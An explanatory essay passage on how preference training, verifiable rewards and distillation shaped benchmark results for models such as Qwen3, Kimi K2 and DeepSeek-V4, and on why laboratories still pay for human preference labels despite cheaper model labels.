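Few reports measure how much each reward contributed. Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 is a partial exception because it gives scores for a 32-billion-parameter model after each stage. After reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks with checked answers, Alibaba added two stages that broadened the model's abilities. Some of the rewards in the last stage came from human preference data. Over these two stages, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 83.8% to 81.4% while general abilities improved, a trade-off Alibaba accepted. Preference training may not have caused the decline, because one of the added stages also taught the model to answer without long reasoning.

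Alibaba also compared two ways of improving an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's answers. On-policy distillation raised its AIME 2024 accuracy to 74.4%, compared with 67.6% for reinforcement learning, and took about a tenth of the computing time. DeepSeek likewise says that distillation avoids the performance losses that are common when one model trains on mixed rewards, but gives no figures.

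Kimi K2's scores are at least consistent with its training. It scored 88.5 on FACTS Grounding, which tests whether answers stay faithful to supplied documents, while GPT-4.1 scored 79.2. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions without documents, Kimi K2 answered 31.0% correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 42.3%. Rewarding answers that the context supports could explain this pattern, because it teaches a model to use a source without teaching it the facts. But the two models differ in many other ways that could also explain it.

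LMArena voters ranked K2 fifth overall and first among open models in July 2025, based on more than 3,000 votes. Its pretrained version scored 35.3% on SimpleQA, slightly above the finished model, though the pretrained version's prompt included five worked examples. Post-training probably made K2 much more useful without teaching it more facts.

DeepSeek-V4 shows more clearly that factual knowledge can improve before preference training or verifiable rewards. On a verified version of SimpleQA, the pretrained DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 28.3% correctly, while the larger pretrained V4-Pro answered 55.2% correctly. A smaller V4 model, trained on nearly the same amount of text, scored only 30.1%, so model size probably mattered more than the amount of data. DeepSeek also filtered mass-produced, auto-generated text out of its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse, although its later training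 relies heavily on model-written responses.

All these figures come from the developers, who choose which benchmarks and comparisons to publish. Much less is known about closed models. In its account of the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI named the kinds of reward it combines but not their weights. System cards for closed models mostly describe tests and safeguards. Reports from open developers may therefore be a poor guide to how leading closed laboratories use human preferences.

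### Why laboratories still pay for human preferences

Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs at least about $1 and sometimes more than $10, while a label from a strong model costs less than a cent. At those rates, 100,000 comparisons cost about $100,000 to over $1 million with human labels and less than $1,000 with model labels. Laboratories still value human labels, despite academic studies that find model labels about as good.

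This is partly because the studies measured different things. Early comparisons mainly tested chat, where models had learned to imitate common preferences, and often used another model to judge the results. Later work covered more kinds of task and found that it worked best to have people label the hard cases and models label the rest. The experiments by Xu and colleagues are consistent with this finding.

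Laboratories may also use human data for benefits that academic benchmarks don't measure. Lambert suggests that it could give a developer finer control over a product or help with character training, which adjusts a model's personality, but he notes that nobody has studied either explanation. A company that wants an assistant with a distinctive manner has a good reason to avoid labels from a judge that its competitors can also use, because assistants trained to suit the same judge would become more alike.

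NVIDIA's practice falls between the two positions. For its recent models, including Nemotron Nano 3, it used both feedback from language models and human preferences collected through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Lambert recommends that newcomers start with AI feedback and expects larger projects to add human data later.

The price laboratories pay for human data is evidence that they expect it to improve their products, but only weak evidence that it makes models more accurate. A company might pay $10 for a comparison because it captures what customers like, even if the annotator couldn't check the facts.

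Human work has also moved to other parts of the process. For Kimi K2, people wrote rubrics for particular kinds of instruction, drafted the first safety prompts and helped collect questions with known answers. Developers can use one rubric or answer key to grade thousands of responses, so an hour of writing one may improve accuracy more than an hour of comparing pairs of responses.
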